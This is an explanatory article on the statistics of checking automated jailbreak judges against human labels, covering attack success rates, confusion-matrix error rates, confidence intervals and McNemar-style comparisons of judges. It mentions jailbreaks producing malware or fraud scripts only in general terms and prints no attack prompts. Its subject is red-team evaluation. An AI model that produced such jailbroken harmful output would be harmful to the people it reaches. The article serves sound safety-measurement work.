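# Small samples in jailbreak evaluation and the uncertainty of judge agreement rates

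## How jailbreak judges are checked against human labels

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as malware or a script for a fraud. To measure how well jailbreaks work, researchers take a list of harmful requests, use an attack method to rewrite each one, send the rewritten prompts to a target model and collect the responses. One response to one harmful request is a case. A person or an automated judge then decides whether the response in each case is harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts judged to have produced harmful output, and it is the main result in most papers in the field.

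*HarmBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, scores each successful case 1 and every other case 0, and defines the attack success rate (ASR) as the average. The hard part is deciding what counts as success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the ASR as an estimate of a quantity that nobody observes directly, namely the probability that an attack succeeds by the criteria the researchers care about. The judge that assigns the scores only approximates those criteria, sometimes poorly.

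Most recent work uses a judge in place of human labelers. A judge is an automated evaluator that labels cases as harmful or harmless. Early judges searched the response for stock refusal phrases and counted a success when they found none. As Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, this method takes little compute and is perfectly reproducible. However, it also counts a response as a success if it avoids refusing but contains nothing useful. Current judges are mostly classifiers trained for the task, or general-purpose language models given the case and written grading instructions.

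### Why people label so few cases

Some studies have people read every response, but there are usually too many responses for that. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges against human labels, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request.

Human labels cost far more than automated grades. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) hired five labellers, who worked until a budget of $2,500 ran out and labelled 1,361 cases, at about $1.84 each. The paper's automated judge could grade a dozen attacks on all 313 of its requests, or 3,756 responses, for less than a dollar. Labelling those responses at the human rate would have cost about $6,900.

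People label a sample to check the judge, and the judge labels everything else. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ask anyone who proposes a new attack or defence to check about 100 examples by hand, which they think takes a manageable amount of time. Some teams label more. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), red-teamers without subject expertise labelled 600 attempts, including some on Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

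Human labelling takes time and effort as well as money. The *HarmBench* team spent several months refining its criteria for what counts as a success, adding points as they met cases that earlier versions had not covered. Hired labellers also need screening. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they had to pass a quiz of ten pre-labelled examples, and the researchers then reviewed 90 of their assignments by hand. The work can also be unpleasant. People had to grade the benchmark in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), which can contain hateful or otherwise disturbing text.

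Most attack attempts fail, so a random sample consists largely of refusals, which most judges should get right. If 5% of responses are harmful, 200 labelled cases will contain about ten harmful ones, and only those ten can be used to estimate how often the judge misses harm.

### From several readers to one label

In a typical check, researchers sample some cases, hide the judge's verdicts and ask one or more people to label each case against written criteria. They then reduce the answers to a single reference label per case and score the judge against it. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, had three experts label 200 responses to jailbreak prompts and took the majority vote. The experts agreed about 95% of the time. The team also added 100 harmless examples from another dataset, chosen because they resemble harmful ones, to see whether the judges would wrongly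 flag them. Instead of a majority vote, other teams take the median or have two people discuss the cases on which they differ.

The human labels used to check a judge are themselves opinions. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator relabelled 124 responses after an interval, and the second label matched the first on 115 of them (93%). The sample over-represented responses on which an automated grader had been inconsistent or had abstained, so easier material would presumably give more consistent labels. Even so, the nine changed labels show that the annotator was not error-free, and Mu therefore writes of a judge's "agreement" with humans and avoids "correctness".

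### A worked example

In this invented example, a team has people label 100 cases, runs its judge on the same cases and counts how often each of the four possible outcomes occurs.

| | Human label: harmful | Human label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 36 (true positives) | 6 (false positives) | 42 |
| Judge: harmless | 4 (false negatives) | 54 (true negatives) | 58 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

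The agreement rate is the share of cases where the judge's label matches the human reference label, here (36 + 54) / 100, or 90%. Papers quote this figure most often. The base rate is the share of cases that the human label marks as harmful, here 40 / 100, or 40%.

The false negative rate is the share of cases humans labeled harmful that the judge calls harmless, here 4 / 40, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of cases humans labeled harmless that the judge calls harmful, here 6 / 60, also 10%. Precision is the share of cases the judge calls harmful that humans also labeled harmful, here 36 / 42, or 86%.

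Each rate has its own denominator, which greatly affects its uncertainty. The agreement rate is calculated from all 100 cases, but the false negative rate is calculated from only the 40 that humans labelled harmful. If a paper reports "100 human-labelled examples", far fewer than 100 of them can show how often its judge misses harm.

Real tables can look much like the invented one. A judge built on GPT-4 had an agreement rate of 90.3%, a false positive rate of 10.0% and a false negative rate of 9.1% against the 300 reference labels in *JailbreakBench* (2024). Those percentages fit 10 false negatives among 110 harmful cases and 19 false positives among 190 harmless ones.

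A judge with a high agreement rate can also make mostly one kind of error. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 200 responses and found that their judge agreed with them on 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge had passed a harmful response as safe. In that sample, it missed 13 of the 112 harmful responses, a false negative rate of about 12%, and flagged 1 of the 88 safe responses, a false positive rate of about 1%.

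Unlike the error rates, precision depends on the base rate as well as on the judge. Suppose the invented judge keeps its two 10% error rates but labels 100 cases, only 10 of them harmful. It correctly flags 9 of the harmful cases and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Agreement is still 90%, but precision falls to 50%. Mu found a milder version of this in real data. On a set of 330 responses, 73 of them harmful, one judge had an agreement rate of 85.5% and a precision of 64.7%, so more than a third of the "successful jailbreaks" it reported were not successes by the human label. Labeling every response harmless would have given 78% agreement on the same set.

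### What a second sample would have shown

The team in the invented example is using its 100 cases to estimate how well the judge will do on the thousands of responses that nobody will read. Even if the judge's agreement rate over all the cases the team could have drawn is exactly 90%, a second random sample of 100 might not show 90 agreements.

If a judge agrees with human labels on 90% of all cases, only about 13% of random samples of 100 cases would contain exactly 90 agreements. About 94% would contain between 85 and 95. A team that found 86 agreements and a team that found 94 might well describe the judge differently in their papers, though both had checked the same judge on the same population of cases. This variation from one random sample to the next is called sampling error.

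The false negative rate is less certain. If the true rate was 10% and every new sample again held 40 harmful cases, about one sample in eight would give an estimate of 2.5% or lower (at most one miss) or 20% or higher (at least eight misses).

In practice, a team has one sample and does not know the true agreement rate, so it usually estimates that rate with a confidence interval. This is a range computed from the sample by a method designed so that, over many repeated samples, a stated share of the ranges, by convention 95%, contain the true rate. For 90 agreements in 100 cases, the Wilson interval, one of several standard methods, runs from about 83% to 94%. A method's coverage is how often its ranges actually contain the true rate. Coverage can be lower than the stated 95%, and this tends to happen with small samples.

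The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is the share of intervals that would contain the true agreement rate if the method were used many times. If a thousand teams each labelled their own 100 cases and computed an interval by a method with correct coverage, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true rate. No team could tell from its own data alone whether its interval was one of them. Many readers take an interval of "83% to 94%" to mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between those two numbers, but the definition doesn't imply this.

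The distinction matters when a team knows something beyond its sample. Suppose twenty earlier checks of a judge on similar cases all found agreement near 90%, and a new sample of 100 shows 99 agreements. The Wilson interval for the new sample is 94.6% to 99.8%. This is a valid 95% interval, but anyone who knows about the earlier checks should be less than 95% confident that it contains the true agreement rate.

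Stating the probability that the true rate lies in a given range requires a prior, an assumption about which rates were plausible before anyone saw the data. The resulting range is called a credible interval and is easy to confuse with a confidence interval. Beyer and colleagues illustrate the problem of small test sets with an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, which gives a 95% interval for the ASR of 41.7% to 58.3%. They introduce the calculation with a uniform prior, but the range they print comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses no prior and gives a confidence interval. A uniform prior would give nearly the same range here, but the 95% would then be the probability that the true ASR lies within it.

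### Errors that more cases do not remove

Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, but halving it takes four times as many labelled cases. If the true agreement rate is 90%, the measured rate typically deviates from it by 3 percentage points at 100 cases, 1.5 points at 400 and 0.3 points at 10,000.

Bias is error that would remain however many cases the team labeled. Chouldechova and colleagues insist on distinguishing it from sampling variation, and they worry more about bias. In Souly and colleagues' data, for example, a judge that looked only for the absence of refusal phrases scored responses 0.484 higher on average than human labelers did, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% margin of ±0.03. More labels would have narrowed that margin but left the bias roughly the same.

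Human labels can expose a judge's bias, but not if the check itself is biased. A common cause is how a team picks its cases. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* sampled 100 responses that the judge had labelled unsafe and 100 that it had labelled safe, to avoid a sample full of safe responses. This is a sensible way to use 200 labels, but the error rates in such a sample do not apply to the full set of responses. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge flags one response in ten. Among 1,000 responses, it would flag 100 and pass 900. If the sample is typical, 99 of the flagged responses are harmful, as are 117 (13%) of those it passed. The judge would then miss 117 of 216 harmful responses, or 54%, compared with 12% in the sample. A gap this large is a good reason to ask how a validation sample was chosen before interpreting its percentages.

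The large audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* has the same limit, but more severely. To save labelling effort, its annotators saw only responses that one judge had already flagged as harmful. Its 6,642 labels therefore provide a lot of information about false alarms but none about the harmful responses that this judge missed.

Correcting labels can also bias the agreement rate upward. After a first comparison, *AI Security Leaderboard* had every disagreement between judge and human relabelled blind and then adjudicated. This removes real labelling mistakes. But if the second pass covers only the disagreements, the agreement rate can rise but not fall, because nobody revisits cases where judge and human made the same mistake.

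A judge's agreement with human labels also depends on how the labellers define harm. *HarmBench* counts a response as a success when the model clearly tries to do what the request asked, even if the code it writes has errors. Souly and colleagues told their labellers to grade how much a response would help a malicious user and to watch for subtle factual mistakes. A fluent, confident but wrong answer can be a success under the first rule and close to a failure under the second. A judge that matches one set of labels perfectly will then disagree with the other, however many cases are labelled.

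Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges, the HarmBench classifier and a fine-tuned StrongREJECT model, on the same 5,269,564 responses. Sampling error is negligible for most purposes at that size, but the judges differed by up to 25% on particular attacks.

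## Confidence intervals for a single agreement or error rate

Agreement rates, error rates and precision are all proportions x/n, where x is the number of cases of some kind among n. If the n cases are independent random draws and the true proportion is p, x follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The observed proportion, written p̂, estimates p. An interval method uses x and n to find the values of p that could plausibly have produced the observed count.

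Statisticians have proposed many ways to calculate a confidence interval for a single rate. The four below include nearly all the ones used in papers on jailbreak judges. The example for each is the invented team's 90 agreements in 100 cases.

### The Wald interval

Over repeated samples, p̂ varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), its standard error. When n is large, the distribution of p̂ is close to a normal (bell-shaped) curve, so about 95% of samples give a p̂ within 1.96 standard errors of p. Nobody knows p, so the Wald method puts p̂ in its place:

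p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 90 agreements in 100 cases, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, and the interval runs from 84.1% to 95.9%.

The Wald interval is too high here because it calculates the standard error from the observed agreement rate instead of the true rate. If the judge's true rate were 83%, the standard error would be 3.8 percentage points instead of 3.0. An observed 90% would then be less than 1.9 standard errors away, which is not especially surprising, yet the interval excludes 83%. If the true rate were 95%, the standard error would be only 2.2 points. An observed 90% would then be 2.3 standard errors below the true rate, yet the interval includes 95%.

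The Wald interval's problem is more where it is centered than how wide it is. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, point out that the more reliable Wilson interval is narrower than the Wald interval whenever p̂ is between 15% and 85%.

The Wald interval's coverage can be poor even when np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, or at least 10, which is the condition textbooks often give for trusting it. The condition also depends on p, which is unknown. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, collected such rules from 11 popular textbooks and rejected all of them. They found that at 100 cases the Wald interval's coverage was generally below 95% except for true rates near one half.

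### The Wilson interval

Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, left the true rate p in the standard error, rather than substituting the observed rate, and solved for p.

Take any candidate value of p. A simple test rejects the candidate if p̂ lies more than 1.96 standard errors away from it, with the standard error computed from the candidate itself. The Wilson interval is the set of all candidates that this test does not reject. Statisticians call this inverting the test. With z = 1.96, a candidate survives if

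|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p)/n

and collecting the powers of p gives a quadratic:

(1 + z²/n)p² − (2p̂ + z²/n)p + p̂² ≤ 0

The left side is a parabola that opens upwards, so the inequality holds between its two roots. Those roots are the limits of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The formula looks worse than it is. For 90 of 100:

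- z² is 3.8416, so z²/n is 0.0384 and the denominator is 1.0384.
- The first part of the numerator is 0.9 + 0.0192 = 0.9192.
- The square root is √(0.0009 + 0.000096) = 0.03156, and 1.96 times that is 0.0619.
- The lower limit is (0.9192 − 0.0619)/1.0384 = 0.826.
- The upper limit is (0.9192 + 0.0619)/1.0384 = 0.945.

The interval is 82.6% to 94.5%, and both endpoints can be checked against the test. If the true rate is 82.6%, the standard error is 3.8 points, and 1.96 standard errors is 7.4 points, the distance from 82.6% to 90%. If the true rate is 94.5%, the standard error is 2.3 points, and 1.96 standard errors is 4.5 points, the distance from 94.5% to 90%. The interval extends further below 90% than above it because sample rates vary more when the true rate is closer to 50%.

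Its midpoint is therefore 88.5% rather than 90%. Agresti and Coull show that the midpoint is a weighted average of p̂ and one half, with weights n/(n + z²) and z²/(n + z²). At 100 cases, one half gets less than 4% of the weight, and its share shrinks as n grows.

Since z² is close to 4, this is nearly the same as adding two agreements and two disagreements to the data. Agresti and Coull's shortcut is to add those four cases and then use the Wald formula. For example, 90 agreements in 100 cases become 92 in 104, which gives an interval of 82.3% to 94.6%. That is close enough for a reader checking a paper with a calculator. Wilson had already mentioned (x + 2)/(n + 4) as an estimate of p. Brown and colleagues recommend the shortcut for samples above 40 cases because it is the easiest to remember. For smaller samples, they recommend the Wilson interval or a related Bayesian interval.

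### The Clopper–Pearson interval

The Wald and Wilson methods both approximate the binomial distribution with a normal curve. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, used the binomial distribution directly. For 90 agreements in a sample of 100, the lower limit is the value of p at which such a sample would contain 90 or more agreements only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the value at which it would contain 90 or fewer equally rarely. These limits are 82.4% and 95.1%.

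No simple formula gives these limits. Clopper and Pearson published charts from which readers could take them, and software now computes them at once.

People often call this the "exact" interval because it uses exact probabilities, but its coverage is not exactly 95%. The number of agreements can only be a whole number, so the method generally cannot leave exactly 2.5% in each tail. Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, and usually higher.

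Statisticians disagree about whether that guarantee is worth having. Brown and colleagues call the interval "wastefully conservative". Agresti and Coull prefer a narrower interval whose coverage is usually close to 95%, even if it sometimes falls short. Several statisticians disagreed in comments the journal printed alongside the review. George Casella wrote, "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that falling short of the stated confidence is worse than exceeding it. They also pointed to other exact intervals that keep the guarantee and are less conservative than Clopper–Pearson. Applied researchers have continued to use exact intervals, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) lists several examples from that year.

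For a judge with 90 agreements in 100 cases, the guarantee widens the interval by less than one percentage point. A team that wants to put a firm upper limit on the harm its judge could be missing might reasonably accept the wider interval.

### The Bayesian interval from a uniform prior

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, and the uniform prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The probability of 90 agreements and 10 disagreements is proportional to p⁹⁰(1 − p)¹⁰. Multiplying this by the flat prior changes nothing, and rescaling it so that the total probability is 1 gives the posterior distribution, here a beta distribution with parameters 91 and 11. In general, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, set it out, the posterior is

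Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1)

Cutting 2.5% off each end leaves a 95% credible interval, which for this sample runs from 82.5% to 94.4%.

The Clopper–Pearson limits are also quantiles of beta distributions, but with slightly different parameters, Beta(x, n − x + 1) for the lower limit and Beta(x + 1, n − x) for the upper. The two methods are therefore easy to mix up, as Beyer and colleagues did.

Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior so that the benchmark results alone determine the error bars. This prior treats a judge as just as likely to agree with humans 10% of the time as 90%, which is implausible for a carefully built judge. A more informed prior could give a tighter interval, but readers would then have to accept the researchers' beliefs as well as their data.

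The table compares the four methods on the team's agreement rate, its false negative rate, and a false negative rate with no misses.

| Method | 90 agreements in 100 | 4 misses in 40 | 0 misses in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 84.1% to 95.9% | 0.7% to 19.3% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 82.6% to 94.5% | 4.0% to 23.1% | 0% to 8.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 82.4% to 95.1% | 2.8% to 23.7% | 0% to 8.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 82.5% to 94.4% | 4.1% to 23.1% | 0.1% to 8.6% |

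The last three rows are so similar that the choice among them rarely changes a conclusion about a judge. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for evaluations of language models. Either takes a line or two of code in SciPy, a standard Python library.

### How the width shrinks with more cases

Suppose now that a judge agrees with the human labels on 90% of the sample, whatever the sample's size. These are the Wilson intervals:

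| Cases | Agreements | 95% Wilson interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 74.4% to 96.5% | 22 |
| 50 | 45 | 78.6% to 95.7% | 17 |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% | 12 |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | 8 |
| 400 | 360 | 86.7% to 92.6% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88.0% to 91.7% | 4 |

An observed agreement rate of 90% on 30 cases is compatible with a true rate as low as 75% or as high as 96%. Even with 200 cases, the true rate could still be 86%.

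As with sampling error, halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many cases, because chance deviations partly cancel out. If the true rate is 90%, the number of agreements has a standard deviation of 3 in 100 cases and 6 in 400. The standard deviation of the agreement rate therefore falls from 3 percentage points to 1.5. In general, the standard deviation of the count grows with the square root of the number of cases, so the standard deviation of the rate shrinks by the same factor.

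This makes precision expensive. At the $1.84 per label that Souly and colleagues paid, increasing the sample from 100 cases to 400 costs $552 and narrows the interval by about 6 points. Increasing it from 400 to 1,600 costs another $2,208 and narrows the interval by about 3 more.

The width also depends on the rate p itself and is greatest at one half, where p(1 − p) is largest. With 100 cases, an observed rate of 50% has a Wilson interval of about 40% to 60%, while a rate of 98% has one of about 93% to 99%.

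These intervals are only right if the n cases are independent. Jailbreak samples often contain several responses to the same request, and a judge that misreads one of them may well misread the others. Suppose the 100 cases are five responses to each of 20 requests, and the judge's mistakes within a request have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the agreement rate is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large as it would be for independent cases, so the 100 cases carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues discuss evaluations with this structure and favour a Bayesian model that gives each group of questions its own success rate. Anyone who uses the simple formulas on grouped data should at least treat the result as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

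### Error rates rest on fewer cases

The invented judge's false negative and false positive rates were both 10%, the same as its disagreement rate, but they are less certain. The false negative rate comes from 4 misses among 40 harmful cases, with a Wilson interval of 4% to 23%. The false positive rate comes from 6 false alarms among 60 harmless cases, with an interval of 5% to 20%. Its precision comes from 36 harmful cases among the 42 it flagged, with an interval of 72% to 93%.

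A team can report that its judge agrees with humans on 90% of cases, plus or minus about 6 points, and still not know whether the judge misses 4% or nearly 25% of harmful responses. For a study of jailbreaks, this false negative rate is probably more important than the agreement rate.

The false negative rate is harder to estimate when harmful cases are rare. If a sample of 200 has only ten harmful cases and the judge misses one of them, the Wilson interval for its false negative rate runs from 2% to 40%. The other 190 cases are enough to estimate the false positive rate quite well. This difference is a good reason for papers to report the counts in all four cells of the confusion matrix.

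When a report gives two error rates side by side, each 95% interval can miss the true value. Because the two rates come from separate cases, both intervals contain their true values only about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), even if each has correct coverage.

### Perfect scores and the rule of three

Suppose the judge had caught all 40 harmful cases. The estimated false negative rate is then 0, and so is the Wald standard error, √(0 × 1/40). The interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly treats 40 cases as proof that the judge never misses a harmful one. Perfect agreement also produces a zero-width interval, whether the sample has 5 cases or 5,000.

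On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that some Wald intervals collapsed to a single point while others extended beyond the possible range of 0% to 100%. The Wald interval for 27 agreements in 30, in the table above, would also extend beyond that range, ending at 100.7%.

A perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. A judge that misses 5% of harmful responses has a 13% chance of catching all 40 in a sample, since 0.95⁴⁰ is about 0.13. To find the highest rate that a perfect score leaves plausible, set the chance of no errors in n cases equal to 5%:

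(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: if a judge makes no errors in n cases, an upper 95% bound on its error rate is about 3/n. The approximation improves as n grows. For 10 cases the rule gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%. For 40 cases the figures are 7.5% and 7.2%, and for 100 cases both are about 3%.

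The bound is one-sided, so it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval allows only 2.5% on each side, and Agresti and Coull give its upper limit as roughly 3.69/n. The two-sided Wilson limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84). For 40 cases, both two-sided methods give 8.8%. A paper that quotes an upper bound should state whether it is one-sided or two-sided.

By this rule, a team that wants to claim with 95% confidence that a judge misses less than 1% of harmful responses needs about 300 responses that humans labeled harmful, with no misses. Even one miss raises the bound substantially. In a sample of 40, the exact one-sided upper bound on the miss rate rises from 7.2% with no misses to 11.3% with one.

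The uniform prior also leads to an older method, Laplace's rule that an event which has occurred m times in a row will occur again with probability (m + 1)/(m + 2). *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces the history of this rule, which Venn and Keynes, among others, ridiculed. If a judge has caught 40 harmful responses out of 40, the rule gives it a 41/42, or 97.6%, chance of catching the next one. The 95% credible interval for its false negative rate is 0.1% to 8.6%, which excludes zero only because the method cuts 2.5% off each end. After a perfect score, it makes more sense to cut the whole 5% off the top, which gives an interval of 0% to 7.0%.

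## Comparing two judges on the same cases

A team that needs a judge usually tries several on the same human-labelled cases and keeps the one that agrees with people most often. Suppose the team in the invented example compares its judge, now called A, with a second judge, B. A was right, meaning that its label matched the human reference label, on 90 of the 100 cases, and B was right on 84. The team wants to know whether A would still be right more often than B on the thousands of responses that nobody has labelled.

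### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

A common shortcut is to compute an interval for each judge and check whether the two overlap. The Wilson intervals are 82.6% to 94.5% for A and 75.6% to 89.9% for B. They overlap, so by this rule the team has found no difference.

The rule gives the wrong answer with more data. Suppose the team labels 400 cases and the proportions stay the same, so A is right on 360 and B on 336. The intervals are now 86.7% to 92.6% and 80.1% to 87.3%. They still overlap, but a lead this large on 400 shared cases would be very unlikely if the judges were equally good.

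Part of the trouble is that the rule adds the two margins of error together. In the 100-case sample, the Wald margins are 5.9 points for A and 7.2 for B, so the Wald intervals separate only if the gap exceeds 13.1 points. That would be the right threshold if A always had its best luck when B had its worst. If each judge had its own random sample of 100 cases, their luck would be independent, and the standard error of the difference would be

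√(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.84 × 0.16/100) = 0.047

This gives a margin of 9.3 points instead of 13.1.

But both judges scored the same responses, and some responses are hard for any judge, such as a fluent answer that contains nothing useful. If a sample happens to include many of these, both agreement rates fall and the difference between them barely changes. Allowing for this reduces the margin of error on the difference to 7.8 points.

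If two Wald intervals do not overlap, the interval for the difference excludes zero, because the margin of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate margins. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which builds jailbreak evaluators on several language models, reports a separate 95% interval for each model. For one of the probabilities its method relies on, Qwen's estimate was 0.80 (0.73 to 0.87) and Ministral's was 0.58 (0.50 to 0.66), so those two clearly differ. Gemma's estimate was also 0.80, but the separate intervals do not show how large a difference between Gemma and Qwen is consistent with the data.

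### The paired table

A paired analysis starts by counting how often the judges were right or wrong together.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 79 | 11 | 90 |
| A wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Both judges were right on 79 cases and both were wrong on 5. Those 84 cases add the same amount to both scores, so they don't affect the difference between them. The other 16 are discordant pairs, cases that one judge labels correctly and the other wrongly. A was right on 11 of them and B on 5, so A's agreement rate is higher by (11 − 5)/100, or 6 percentage points.

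Since a case can only be labelled harmful or harmless, the discordant pairs are the cases on which the two judges give different labels. The team can therefore find them without human labels. If it only wants to know which judge is better, and by how much, it can run both on a random sample and ask people to label only the responses where the judges differ. In this example, that would have taken 16 human labels instead of 100, but the team would not have learned either judge's agreement rate.

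### McNemar's test

*Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (McNemar, 1947) introduced the standard test for a table like this. If the judges are equally accurate over all cases, A is as likely as B to be the correct judge in a discordant case, so the 16 discordant cases should behave like 16 tosses of a fair coin.

The exact form of the test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5. Of the 65,536 possible sequences of 16 tosses, 6,885 contain five heads or fewer, which is 10.5%. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.21. A lead like A's would not be unusual if the judges were equally accurate, but 100 cases were not enough to tell whether they are.

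A large-sample version of the test divides the difference between the two discordant counts by the square root of their sum. Here that is 6/√16 = 1.5, and the normal curve gives a p-value of 0.13.

The gap between 0.21 and 0.13 is typical, because the exact test is conservative. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013), Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake calculated how often each version would give a significant result when no difference existed, across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, the exact test's false positive rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The large-sample version's rate was above 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never above 5.4%.

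They recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its false-positive rate stayed under 5% in every scenario. For the invented judges, it gives a p-value of 0.14. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares text classifiers, uses the mid-p test when there are fewer than 20 discordant pairs and the large-sample version otherwise.

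As with the Clopper–Pearson interval, some teams will want the guarantee that the exact test gives and the mid-p test does not. It therefore seems too strong to leave the exact test out entirely, as Fagerland and colleagues would.

Readers can also use the exact test to check published comparisons quickly. If the same judge is right in every discordant case, five such cases give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, and six give 0.031. Adding discordant cases split equally between the judges only raises the p-value. So if two judges' totals differ by fewer than six cases, the difference cannot be significant at the 5% level under the exact test, however their errors overlap. On 100 cases, this applies to any gap smaller than 6 percentage points.

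### An interval for the difference

A p-value of 0.21 does not tell the team how much better A might be. For that it needs an interval for the difference.

Give each case a score of +1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference in agreement, and Bowyer and colleagues show that the usual formula for the uncertainty of an average applies to such scores directly. If b is the number of cases on which only A was right, c the number on which only B was right and n the number of cases, the simple interval is

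(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

For the team's data, the square root is √(16 − 0.36) = 3.95. The margin is 1.96 × 3.95/100, or 7.8 points. The interval runs from −1.8 to 13.8 points, so A could be anywhere from about 2 points worse than B to nearly 14 points better.

With 400 cases in the same proportions, 44 discordant cases favour A and 20 favour B. The margin of error halves to 3.9 points, the interval for the difference runs from 2.1 to 9.9 points, and the exact p-value is about 0.004. The team could now be fairly confident that A is better, though the separate intervals for A and B still overlap.

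The formula needs b and c, which cannot be worked out from the two agreement rates. Here are three ways in which A could have made 10 errors and B 16 on the same 100 cases:

| Errors the judges share | Only A right | Only B right | Simple 95% interval, in points | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 1.3 to 10.7 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 11 | 5 | −1.8 to 13.8 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 16 | 10 | −3.9 to 15.9 | 0.33 |

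If B repeats all of A's errors and adds six of its own, the difference is significant. If the judges never err on the same case, the paired margin is 9.9 points, wider than the 9.3 points for independent samples. Real judges probably share some errors, since they tend to find the same responses hard. Readers of a paper that reports only "90%" and "84%" can't tell these situations apart, but they could if it also reported b and c.

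### Newcombe's and Tango's intervals

The simple interval is the Wald interval applied to differences, and it has the same faults in small samples. Its width is zero when both judges are right and wrong on the same cases, and it can extend beyond the largest possible difference, 100 percentage points. *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions* (Newcombe, 1998) gives an example with 100 pairs, 98 of them discordant in the same direction, where the upper limit is 100.7 percentage points.

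Newcombe compared ten methods. The one he recommends for easy calculation, his method 10, starts from the Wilson interval for each proportion and combines the two. For judges A and B, it works like this:

- A's Wilson interval extends 7.4 points below its observed 90% and 4.5 points above it. B's extends 8.4 points below its observed 84% and 5.9 points above it.
- The correlation between A being right and B being right is (79 × 5 − 11 × 5 − 50)/√(90 × 10 × 84 × 16), or 0.26. The 50 is half the number of cases, a correction Newcombe subtracts when the correlation is positive.
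- The difference would be smaller than it looks if A's true rate were lower and B's were higher. The distance to the lower limit is therefore √(7.4² + 5.9² − 2 × 0.26 × 7.4 × 5.9) = 8.2 points.
- The difference would be larger than it looks if A's true rate were higher and B's were lower. The distance to the upper limit is √(4.5² + 8.4² − 2 × 0.26 × 4.5 × 8.4) = 8.4 points.

The interval runs from −2.2 to 14.4 points. The more the judges' errors coincide, the higher the correlation and the narrower the interval.

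Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, instead applies Wilson's method to the difference itself. The interval contains every candidate value λ for the true difference that satisfies

|b − c − nλ| ≤ 1.96 × √(n(2q + λ − λ²))

Here q is the best estimate of the share of cases on which only B is right, given that the difference is λ. Tango shows that q is the larger root of a quadratic equation, so a short program can find the limits by trying values of λ.

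For the invented judges, the interval's limits are −2.0 and 14.6 points. If the true difference were 14.6 points, the standard error would be 4.4 points, and 1.96 standard errors would be 8.6 points, which is the distance from the observed difference of 6 points to 14.6. When λ is 0, Tango's test is the large-sample version of McNemar's test, so the interval contains zero exactly when McNemar's test finds no significant difference.

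| Method | 95% interval for A minus B, in points |
|---|---|
| Independent samples (wrong here) | −3.3 to 15.3 |
| Simple paired | −1.8 to 13.8 |
| Newcombe | −2.2 to 14.4 |
| Tango | −2.0 to 14.6 |

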